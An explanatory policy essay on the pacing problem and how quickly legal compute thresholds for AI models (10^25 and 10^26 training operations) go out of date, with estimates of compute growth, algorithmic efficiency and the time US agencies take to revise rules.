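# The pacing problem and the legal limits on revising AI technical thresholds

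## What is the pacing problem, and why does it matter for numbers in AI rules?

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast the law governing it can change. Legal scholars have described it in nanotechnology, genetics and the internet. It is unusually concrete in artificial intelligence because several AI laws apply to a model once the computation used to train it passes a fixed amount, such as 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. A number like this, which determines which models or developers a rule covers, is a technical threshold. Most people who defend these thresholds concede that they will go out of date, but argue that regulators can revise them. The strength of that argument depends on the legal procedures for revision, which differ greatly between jurisdictions.

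### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Much of the later writing on the subject goes back to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection by lawyers, ethicists and engineers. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, attributed the gap to two causes. The first is that legislators wrote many legal frameworks as if the technology would not change. Andrew Askland writes in the book's introduction that regulations often address "a snapshot of a technology" which has since moved on. Marchant's second cause is that the institutions that could update the frameworks have slowed down. A legislature may not return to a subject for decades, and agencies must support each new rule with more analysis than the last.

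Marchant later applied the idea to AI. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) describes the problem as technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. In it, Marchant favored soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that courts do not enforce directly.

The EU's AI Act ran into the pacing problem before it became law. As Tekla Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the European Commission's 2021 proposal had no definition of general-purpose AI, because it dealt only with systems built for particular purposes. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out after that, and negotiators spent the last weeks of 2023 arguing over how the Act should cover such models. The Act's compute threshold came out of those negotiations.

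Not everyone sees the gap between technological and legal change as a problem. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally", and he mostly welcomed the gap.

The pacing problem overlaps with an older idea, the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in a 1980 book on the social control of technology. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, so "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Adam Thierer's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) treats the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing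 problem.

For thresholds, it helps to distinguish the pacing problem from the Collingridge dilemma. The pacing problem is about how fast law changes relative to technology. The dilemma is about what people know and what they can still change. Speed alone does not remove it, because even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not have known in 2023 where to set the number. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later, a property that Genus and Stirling discuss as corrigibility. On paper, a compute threshold that a regulator can change is such a decision, but the pacing problem returns because the regulator has to correct the threshold before the technology moves again.

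### Training compute and the two main numbers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, it would take about 53,000 of these chips to reach 10^25 operations in a week, and ten times as many to reach 10^26.

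Legislators worry about what an AI model can do and what harm might follow, but both are hard to measure, especially before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote for the state's governor, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what someone can measure. Training compute is one such compromise, an easily measured proxy for capability or risk.

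Heim and Koessler give the fullest case for compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws". A developer can easily calculate the compute used and can estimate it before training starts, so duties can attach to a model before it is finished. Cutting compute to stay under the threshold generally produces a worse model, which discourages evasion. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Training also costs more as compute rises. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so the rule doesn't reach small firms and most universities.

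They also acknowledge that the proxy is crude. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its error in predicting data), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees and concludes that a compute threshold should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Both works would use the threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

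Two training-compute thresholds dominate AI rules. Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set 10^26 operations as the threshold for developers to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the European threshold as in force and the American one as revoked. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the 10^26 figure.

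Heim and Koessler read the tenfold difference as deliberate. In 2024 the American threshold was higher than any existing model reached, so it would first apply to the next generation, while the European threshold already covered the most advanced models on the market.

### Where a number can sit

How hard a threshold is to change depends first on the kind of document that contains it.

Changing a number in a statute takes an amending bill, a majority in each chamber and usually an executive's signature, and legislators must find time for the bill among everything else they want to do. The thresholds in California and New York are in statutes. The European one is too, since the European Parliament and the Council of the EU passed the AI Act as legislation, even though it is formally a "Regulation".

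In American law, a regulation is a rule that an agency makes under a power the legislature has granted. The agency can change a number in the regulation without a new statute, but it ordinarily has to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule with its reasons.

Guidance is an agency's published explanation of how it interprets the law or plans to apply it. The agency can revise guidance at any time, but guidance does not bind companies as a statute or regulation does. A developer disadvantaged by a number in a guidance document can therefore argue that the law contains no such number.

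Legislatures often write a number into a statute and give someone else the power to change it, which lawyers call delegation. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, for example, requires the Commission to amend the threshold through a "delegated act" when technical progress makes that necessary. The amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Executive Order 14110 similarly required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. That requirement lasted as long as the order did, about fifteen months.

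Splitting a rule between two documents can also cause problems if only one is revised. In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to impose stricter duties on regions the further they exceeded the national ozone limit. It based this scale on the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. That limit was set in a regulation, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was required by statute to review every five years. In 1997 the EPA changed both the level and the averaging method. Congress had forgotten to provide for updating the scale in the statute, so the scale no longer fitted the limit, and a good deal of litigation followed.

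### The three parts of revision lag

Revision lag is the time between a technical change that makes a threshold wrong and the day a corrected threshold takes effect. In that time, someone has to notice that the number is wrong, someone with authority has to decide on a new one, and the new number has to gain legal force.

Law plays only a modest part in noticing that a threshold needs revising. It can require developers to report what they train, but researchers do most of the work by testing models and estimating how much compute was used to train them. Law plays a larger part in choosing a new number and giving it legal force. It determines who may choose the number, what evidence they need, whom they must consult, who can block the result and how long everyone must wait before it becomes binding.

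The three can take very different amounts of time. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to American food law, banned any additive that tests had found to cause cancer in people or animals, in effect setting a threshold of zero. Toxicologists noticed fairly soon that zero was unworkable, since about half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and most food contains traces of such chemicals. The Food and Drug Administration and the EPA decided to exempt trivial risks, but courts repeatedly stopped them, ruling that only Congress could alter the clause. Congress did so in 1996, after a delay that had very little to do with the science.

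Revising compute thresholds is also likely to be contentious, because it isn't obvious whether they should go up or down. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) says the threshold has to come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. But Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper computing brings startups and academics over a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that models just above it are harmless. An agency has to weigh missed dangers against burdens on small developers, which is a policy judgment that the losing side will have reason to contest.

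### The argument from revisability

Proponents defend compute thresholds such as 10^26 operations as rough indicators of risk, not as exact points at which models become dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international mechanism to pause AI development, calls compute a pragmatic and indirect proxy for risk. It accepts that better algorithms will make compute a less reliable proxy. It therefore recommends that experts meet regularly to reset the limits and that regulators have the power to revise them quickly, modelled on the Commission's power under the AI Act. Heim and Koessler also expect that thresholds will need updating, and suggest that regulators review them at least every couple of months.

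This reasoning holds up, because a proxy need not follow a law of nature if someone corrects it when it drifts. But it shifts the burden from computer science to administrative law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names three assumptions behind a fixed threshold: that someone can reliably measure or report training compute, that the number separates riskier systems from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so as the field advances. A defender who relies on revision can drop the third assumption for any particular number, but must instead assume that a corrected number can take effect before the old one has been wrong for too long or by too much.

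The error in an outdated threshold compounds over time. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous capability falls by a factor *g* every year, and revising the threshold takes *L* years. A threshold that was right at the start is then too high by a factor of *g*^*L* on the day its replacement takes effect. If the requirement halves each year and revision takes three years, the threshold ends up eight times too high. The replacement will also be eight times too high if the regulator set it to the correct value at the start of those three years. The regulator could set a lower number based on where the trend is heading, but would then have to defend a forecast instead of a measurement.

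The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker warned in 2024 that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply, in part, that the link between compute and risk will probably weaken gradually. That is somewhat reassuring, but only if the legal process can revise thresholds faster than the link weakens.

### Can general principles do the work instead?

Worries about pace may be overdone, because law has often caught up with technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds more success than one would expect from Collingridge's dilemma. Americans, for example, began cleaning up car emissions only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they succeeded. According to the article, catching up was easiest where the mechanism of harm was already familiar,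 and it counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime was reversible. The article's harder cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, which describes general-purpose AI fairly well.

The legal scholar Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and defends doing less. Dickinson argues that the general law of fraud, negligence and contract is ready for new technology because it was not written for any particular technology. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) give the example of defamation, where liability has never depended on whether a human composed the false statement, so courts can extend it to a chatbot's output without a new statute. They use compute thresholds as one example of what goes wrong when lawmakers write rules for a specific technology. Lawmakers meant the thresholds to cover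 only the very largest models, but they will end up covering many more.

In these cases, the wording of the law lets it adapt. Legal theorists distinguish rules, which fix the content of the law in advance, from standards, which leave some of it to whoever applies them later. A speed limit is a rule. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, which Dickinson notes Montana tried from 1995 to 1998, is a standard. A judge deciding in 2030 whether an AI developer took reasonable care can look at what careful developers do that year, but if the law instead sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, the judge can only count the operations.

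Regulators have some room to interpret what counts toward the compute total. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Such a choice can push a borderline model over the threshold, but it cannot change the threshold itself, just as the food agencies could not read an exception for trivial risks into the Delaney Clause.

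Replacing the number with a standard would also have drawbacks. Courts applying general principles mostly act after someone has been harmed, whereas the duties triggered by compute thresholds, such as testing a model and securing it against theft, are supposed to apply before any harm occurs. A developer can also work out before a training run whether it will pass 10^26 operations, but could not work out whether a word like "dangerous" will apply. The AI Act tries to combine the two approaches. Its underlying standard is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that they do. Heim and Koessler read that standard as referring to a moving frontier, which would mean that the Commission has to keep updating the number to match.

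## How quickly does a compute threshold go out of date?

Two opposing trends make a compute threshold out of date. Developers use more compute to train models every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models and may need to rise. But better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute than the threshold, so it may need to fall.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the rule's aim. If legislators want to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as the largest training runs grow, or it will eventually cover many models well behind the frontier. If they want to cover every model that could, for example, help an amateur make a pathogen, it has to fall as models need less training compute to gain that ability.

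Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) considered this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. They favor aiming at the frontier, using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that lowering the threshold to follow a fixed capability would cover many older models, and regulators have limited staff to assess them. They also argue that a capability may become less dangerous as society builds defenses against it, sometimes with the help of other AI models. That is plausible for some kinds of cyberattack, but less obviously so for pathogens. Where defenses lag, there is still a case for lowering the threshold to follow a fixed capability.

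### Growth in training runs

Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The growth came from better chips, longer training runs and larger numbers of chips, with the number of chips now contributing most. The physical capacity for large runs has kept growing since. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

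At such rates, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI found 11 models above 10^23 operations in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Its list for the European threshold of 10^25, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold and another 22 that Epoch could not confidently rule out. Many of the compute figures behind these counts are estimates, because developers often don't publish their training compute. Where it has nothing better, Epoch infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold.

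Forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 vary widely. Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative count for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, and their intervals across those dates range from 25 to 2,007 models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A regulator could assess 25 models individually but hardly 2,000, so this uncertainty makes it difficult even to plan staffing.

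The American threshold of 10^26 delays the problem, but not for long. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counted only models that had their own new training run, so a law that treats each modified version as a separate model would cover more. The median projection assumes that the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030, which would require a computing cluster costing about $200 billion.

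### Gains in efficiency

Efficiency is harder to measure than compute, because someone first has to decide when two models are equally capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

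*C* = *a* ln *F* + *b*

*a* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing larger and smaller models within each generation of Meta's Llama family, which share a training recipe, gave an average *a* of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, a developer can match last year's capability with about a sixth of the compute, a reduction by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168).

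The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls six-fold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from *a*, which rests on three generations of Llama. The first two imply yearly gains of about five-fold and four-fold, but the third implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result but have no good reason to discard it. They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, because they had too little data to test this.

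Their other estimate, which is based on the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, is nine-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This is arguably the more relevant figure for a rule aimed at a fixed capability, because such a rule fails as soon as any developer can reach that capability with less compute than the threshold.

Older measurements would have suggested that a threshold stays current for much longer. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. This means that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year.

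Under these two trends, a threshold should rise if the rule aims to track the frontier and fall if it aims to track a fixed capability. Suppose 10^25 was right for both purposes when EU negotiators settled on it in December 2023. After three years in which training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, a threshold aimed at the frontier should be about 9 × 10^26. If efficiency improved six-fold a year over the same period, a threshold aimed at a fixed capability should be about 5 × 10^22. These numbers differ by a factor of roughly 20,000, so a compromise between them would serve neither purpose well.

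### Frontier models below 10^26

A compute threshold can target the most advanced models only if those models also use the most training compute. Erben and colleagues thought that this was still broadly true. They based their framework on the premise that compute grows faster than efficiency improves, although they noted that the measurements were very uncertain. On that basis, they recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 would cover too many models.

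The premise now looks weaker. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to algorithmic progress, which has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said many of the models used far less than 10^26 and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. It also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

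If the Commission had followed the JRC study's advice and raised the threshold to 10^26, most of the Claude models of 2026 would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk, though the Commission could still have designated them individually. Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26, would have stayed above the threshold, even though the best models of 2026 are far more capable. California and New York already use 10^26, so the disclosure matters for their laws too.

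Erben and colleagues had acknowledged that their framework could fail if, among other things, efficiency gains overtook growth in compute. They wrote that the threshold might then have to be lowered, perhaps with an exemption for older models.

The disclosure leaves some room for the premise, because it covers only "most" models and the exceptions may be the ones that matter most. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10^26. He also guessed that the company's next big run would use about 1.5 × 10^27. If so, compute may again distinguish the very best models for a while. But Kaplan's statement covers one company in one year and gives no growth rate, so it doesn't show which trend is faster. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of six-fold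 is above the four- to five-fold growth in compute, but their range easily includes values below it.

### The longest acceptable lag

A threshold whose correct value drifts by a factor *g* every year is, as before, wrong by a factor of *g*^*L* after *L* years. If the regulator can tolerate an error of up to a factor *k*, then *g*^*L* must not exceed *k*, and taking logarithms gives the longest acceptable lag in years:

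*L* = ln *k* / ln *g*

At *g* = 6, a regulator who can tolerate a three-fold error has about 7 months to revise the threshold, and one who can tolerate a ten-fold error has about 15 months. If the revision takes three years, the threshold is wrong by a factor of 216 by the end. The same formula applies whether the threshold should be falling or rising.

| Yearly drift *g* | Longest lag for *k* = 3 | Longest lag for *k* = 10 | Error after three years |
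|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (efficiency, 2012–2019, Hernandez and Brown) | 25 months | 53 months | 5-fold |
| 4.6 (growth in training runs, Epoch AI) | 9 months | 18 months | 97-fold |
| 6 (efficiency, most capable models, Ho and colleagues) | 7 months | 15 months | 216-fold |
| 9 (efficiency, most efficient models, Ho and colleagues) | 6 months | 13 months | 729-fold |
| 40 (top of the range for the most efficient models) | 4 months | 7 months | 64,000-fold |

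Because the lag grows with the logarithm of *k*, raising the tolerated error from *k* = 10 to *k* = 100 only doubles the time available. The lag also isn't very sensitive to the exact rate of drift. For rates between 4.6 and 9, which cover the central estimates for both trends, the lag for a ten-fold error is between 13 and 18 months.

No value of *k* is obviously correct. The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a regulator who accepts a ten-fold error is treating them as interchangeable. A tolerance much below two makes little sense because, according to Erben and colleagues, the two standard ways of estimating a model's training compute can give results that differ by a factor of two.

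The lag includes the time it takes to notice the error, and that time may be increasing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review by the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

If a regulator can tolerate an error of a factor *k* in either direction, it can gain time by starting with a threshold that is wrong by *k* in one direction and keeping it until it is wrong by *k* in the other. This doubles the longest tolerable lag, to about 15 months for *k* = 3 and 31 months for *k* = 10 at six-fold annual drift. For a fixed-capability rule, though, it requires deliberately setting the threshold too low at first and imposing duties on developers whose models don't yet warrant them.

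The formula also assumes that *g* is steady, and it probably isn't. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, which Epoch AI links to the arrival of reasoning models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any later training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute and better algorithms both reduce loss, so neither result directly measures *g*, but both suggest that a rate estimated from past years can itself be badly out of date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks another burst of algorithmic breakthroughs could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to it, according to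 Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

A revision schedule can prove too slow if efficiency improves faster than expected. An agency that expects a six-fold improvement each year and tolerates a ten-fold error might plan to revise its threshold every 15 months. If efficiency instead improves 20-fold a year, the threshold will be off by a factor of about 42 by the time the agency revises it.

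### A wrong value and a wrong quantity

Revising a compute threshold, however quickly, only helps if some other number of operations would separate the models that need scrutiny from those that don't. The discussion so far has assumed that such a number exists. It doesn't exist if some models that need scrutiny were trained with less compute than some that don't. In that case, the threshold is based on the wrong quantity.

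Reinforcement learning is one cause of this. After pretraining on large amounts of text, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training process rewards successful attempts. An operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one used for pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, according to figures from Kaplan's post that 机器之心 reproduces. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretraining loss than all three but scored 137, lower than o1 and o3.

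OpenAI's o3 probably took less compute to train than the weaker GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4o and 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, but has no estimate for o3. If o3 started from a base about the size of GPT-4o, reinforcement learning would have had to add more than two-thirds to the total for o3 to overtake GPT-4.5. For comparison, all training after pretraining took about 20% of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If reinforcement learning added less than two-thirds for o3, any threshold low enough to cover o3 would also cover GPT-4.5, and any threshold between the two would cover only GPT-4.5.

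Counting reinforcement learning in the total, as the AI Act seems to require, doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's figure of under 10^26 already includes it, as backslashN notes. The total weights every operation equally, regardless of how much it contributes.

Inference compute, meaning the operations a model performs when someone uses it, is even further from what the thresholds measure. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and do better on hard problems when they can take more steps. The same trained parameters can therefore perform quite differently depending on how much inference compute the user uses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the AI Act's cutoff may miss this source of capability unless the phrase about cumulative compute used for training is read quite broadly. Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty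 and declined to infer the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because the usual relationship between the two might not apply to them.

Distillation poses a different problem for compute thresholds because a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a large "teacher" gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates for this reason, so the six-fold figure does not measure how little compute a student needs to catch up. Regulators could count the teacher's training toward the student's total, but then many small models would be counted as if they had used as much compute as a very large one. Erben and colleagues would add only the operations the trained teacher performs for the student, so a capable student could still have a low total. If a developer merged ten models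 of 10^25 operations each, they would count the result as 10^25, the compute of its largest component, though they admit that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute.

A low enough threshold would catch all these models, but it would also catch many others. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that at least 324 models had used more than 10^23 operations, about ten times as many as it had found at 10^25. Erben and colleagues concluded that compute-based rules would fail altogether if developers kept reusing old base models and improving them with little additional compute. Drastically lowering the threshold would then give regulators far more work without reliably identifying frontier models. Erben and colleagues saw no sign in 2025 that developers were relying on old base models in this way. The OpenAI figures suggest that this had at least begun, although developers have also kept training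 better base models.

Switching to another single measure can create the same problem. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss together with other measurements. Loss automatically reflects better pretraining algorithms, but it misses improvements made after pretraining. A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea as one part of a wider set of limits, but they think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

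Changing what a threshold measures also requires broader legal authority than changing the figure. If a statute lets an agency adjust only the number of training operations, the agency needs new legislation before it can count inference compute or use a capability test instead.

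## How long does a US federal agency take to change a number?

A US federal agency can change a number in one of its regulations in under a year if it treats the change as urgent and few people object. Contested rules with large economic effects more often take two and a half to four years. The public comment period and the wait before a rule takes effect make up only two to four months of that. Agencies spend much of the rest preparing a proposal, and then a final rule, that can survive a lawsuit.

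### From first draft to binding rule

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out notice-and-comment rulemaking. Court decisions and presidential orders have since added to it.

An agency starts by building a record of the studies, data and analysis that support the new number. For a compute threshold, that would include estimates of the compute behind recent models, tests of what those models can do, and an account of the cost to developers. The agency has to do most of this work before it publishes anything, because courts reject a proposal that does not identify the studies and data behind the rule. Pierce (2012) says in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that the proposal for a major rule runs to at least scores of pages, and often hundreds.

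If the rule is "significant" under Executive Order 12866 of 1993, the agency then sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews regulations and coordinates between agencies. For the most economically important rules, the agency must also send an assessment of costs, benefits and alternatives. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says OIRA review typically adds several months. OIRA can waive its review, and Congress can exempt a rule from it by statute.

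Next, the agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period, but agencies commonly allow 30 or 60 days.

The agency must then answer every comment that raises a material point. This used to be quick. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, quote a 1959 rule in which the National Park Service dealt with all the comments in one sentence. In 1986 the same agency needed nearly 6,000 words to summarize and answer comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park in Washington.

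An agency normally sends a significant rule back to OIRA before publishing the final version. The APA requires only a "concise general" statement of the rule's basis and purpose, but courts have come to expect a detailed one.

The final rule usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication. For "major" rules, broadly those with the largest economic effects, the Congressional Review Act extends the wait to 60 days after Congress receives the rule or the Federal Register publishes it, whichever is later. Department of Energy officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they allow 75 days for some major rules in case Congress is slow to process them.

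### A fast case and a typical case

No study gives a duration for every step. In the table below, the comment periods and final delays follow law and common practice. The other entries are assumptions that fit the total durations researchers have measured. The fast case is a rule that the agency is rushing and few people oppose, and the typical case is a contested rule.

| Step | Fast case | Typical contested case |
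|---|---|---|
| Build the record and draft the proposal | 3 months | 18 months |
| White House review of the proposal | 1 month | 3 months |
| Public comment | 1 month | 2 months |
| Answer comments and draft the final rule | 3 months | 8 months |
| White House review of the final rule | 1 month | 3 months |
| Delay before the rule takes effect | 1 month | 2 months |
| Total | 10 months | 36 months |

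At six-fold annual drift, a threshold aimed at a fixed capability becomes about 4.5 times too high in 10 months. A regulator who can tolerate a ten-fold error has 15 months to revise the threshold, which is enough in the fast case but not in the typical one. Neither total includes the time needed to notice that the threshold is wrong.

### How long rules have taken in practice

The most quoted average comes from GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), which reviewed rules issued between January 2006 and May 2008. The 16 rules that GAO studied in detail took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample is small, and GAO had little other data because the agencies kept few records of how long their rules took. Twelve of the 16 rules went through White House review, which led to changes in 10.

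The advocacy group Public Citizen found a somewhat lower average of about 2.5 years for economically significant rules, and almost four years for those from the EPA, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Public Citizen counted from when a rule first appeared in the government's published regulatory agenda, so its figures exclude any earlier work. Rules that began with an advance notice, an extra round of public consultation before the proposal, took over four years. That may be because the extra round takes time, or because agencies use it for their hardest rules.

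Agencies' own estimates range from six months to over four years, according to *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023). The Department of Transportation estimates an average of 1.5 years, and the Food and Drug Administration 3.5 years. Van Arsdale and Frazier add that a minor change to a definition might take less time.

### The dispute over ossification

Many administrative lawyers believe that rulemaking has "ossified". In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that courts, Congress and the White House kept adding requirements until agencies could no longer issue the rules they needed in a reasonable time and looked for ways to avoid rulemaking altogether.

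Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this claim twice and found much less delay than it implies. Their 2010 study covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006, and they concluded that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly. Procedural constraints seemed to speed rules up at first, though this effect might fade or reverse the longer a proposal stayed pending.

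Their 2012 study went back further, to compare rulemaking before and after the supposed ossification. It covered every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or issued between 1950 and 1990, including 2,718 final rules, and split them at the end of 1975. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and turned nearly 88% of its proposals into final rules, compared with nearly 89% in the earlier period.

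Yackee and Yackee found that rulemaking had slowed down. They used a method that medical researchers use to track the share of patients still alive over time, and counted a proposal as alive until its final rule came out. In the earlier period, about 80% of proposals became final within 200 days and 90% within a year. In the later period, about 40% became final within 200 days and 65% within a year, and it took roughly two years to reach 90%. They did not think this amounted to ossification, because McGarity had described one to two years as normal in the 1960s and complained about rules taking five. Only 17 of the rules they studied took five years or more.

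Pierce, an administrative law professor who had long accepted the ossification thesis, replied that the study measured time only from the proposal, when much of the work is already done. Wendy Wagner and colleagues examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants and found that the agency spent on average four years per rule before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. Pierce also objected that the study mixed a few important rules with many minor ones. Only about 100 rules a year are economically significant, and Pierce argued that ossification affects only high-stakes, controversial rules of roughly that kind.

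Pierce then applied the EPA ratio to the Interior Department and suggested that most of its rules had really taken six to eight years. That inference is weak, because rules on toxic air pollutants need far more preparation than most rules about parks or grazing land. But the Interior data do support the point about stakes. After 1973 the department's Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide which species to protect under the Endangered Species Act, and these decisions often involved complex science and political conflict. The Service finished slightly under 60% of these rules within a year of proposing them, compared with virtually all of its other rules.

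The rest of the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. It also cites a study of 71 cases in which courts sent rules back, which found that this did not seriously hinder the agencies' policy goals. But Pierce concedes that nobody has systematically timed a large sample of economically significant rules, the evidence most needed to resolve the dispute. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) calls the evidence on ossification mixed, and suggests that agencies issue fewer rules partly because they put more into each one. If so, a change to a threshold might have to wait for the rest of a larger package.

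A change to a compute threshold could fall on either side of this dispute. The change is technically small because the agency replaces one number with another. But it would affect a few rich companies, and a lower threshold could subject them to costly duties, so the first revision would probably resemble an endangered-species decision more than a parking rule. Later revisions might become routine if the agency used the same method each time.

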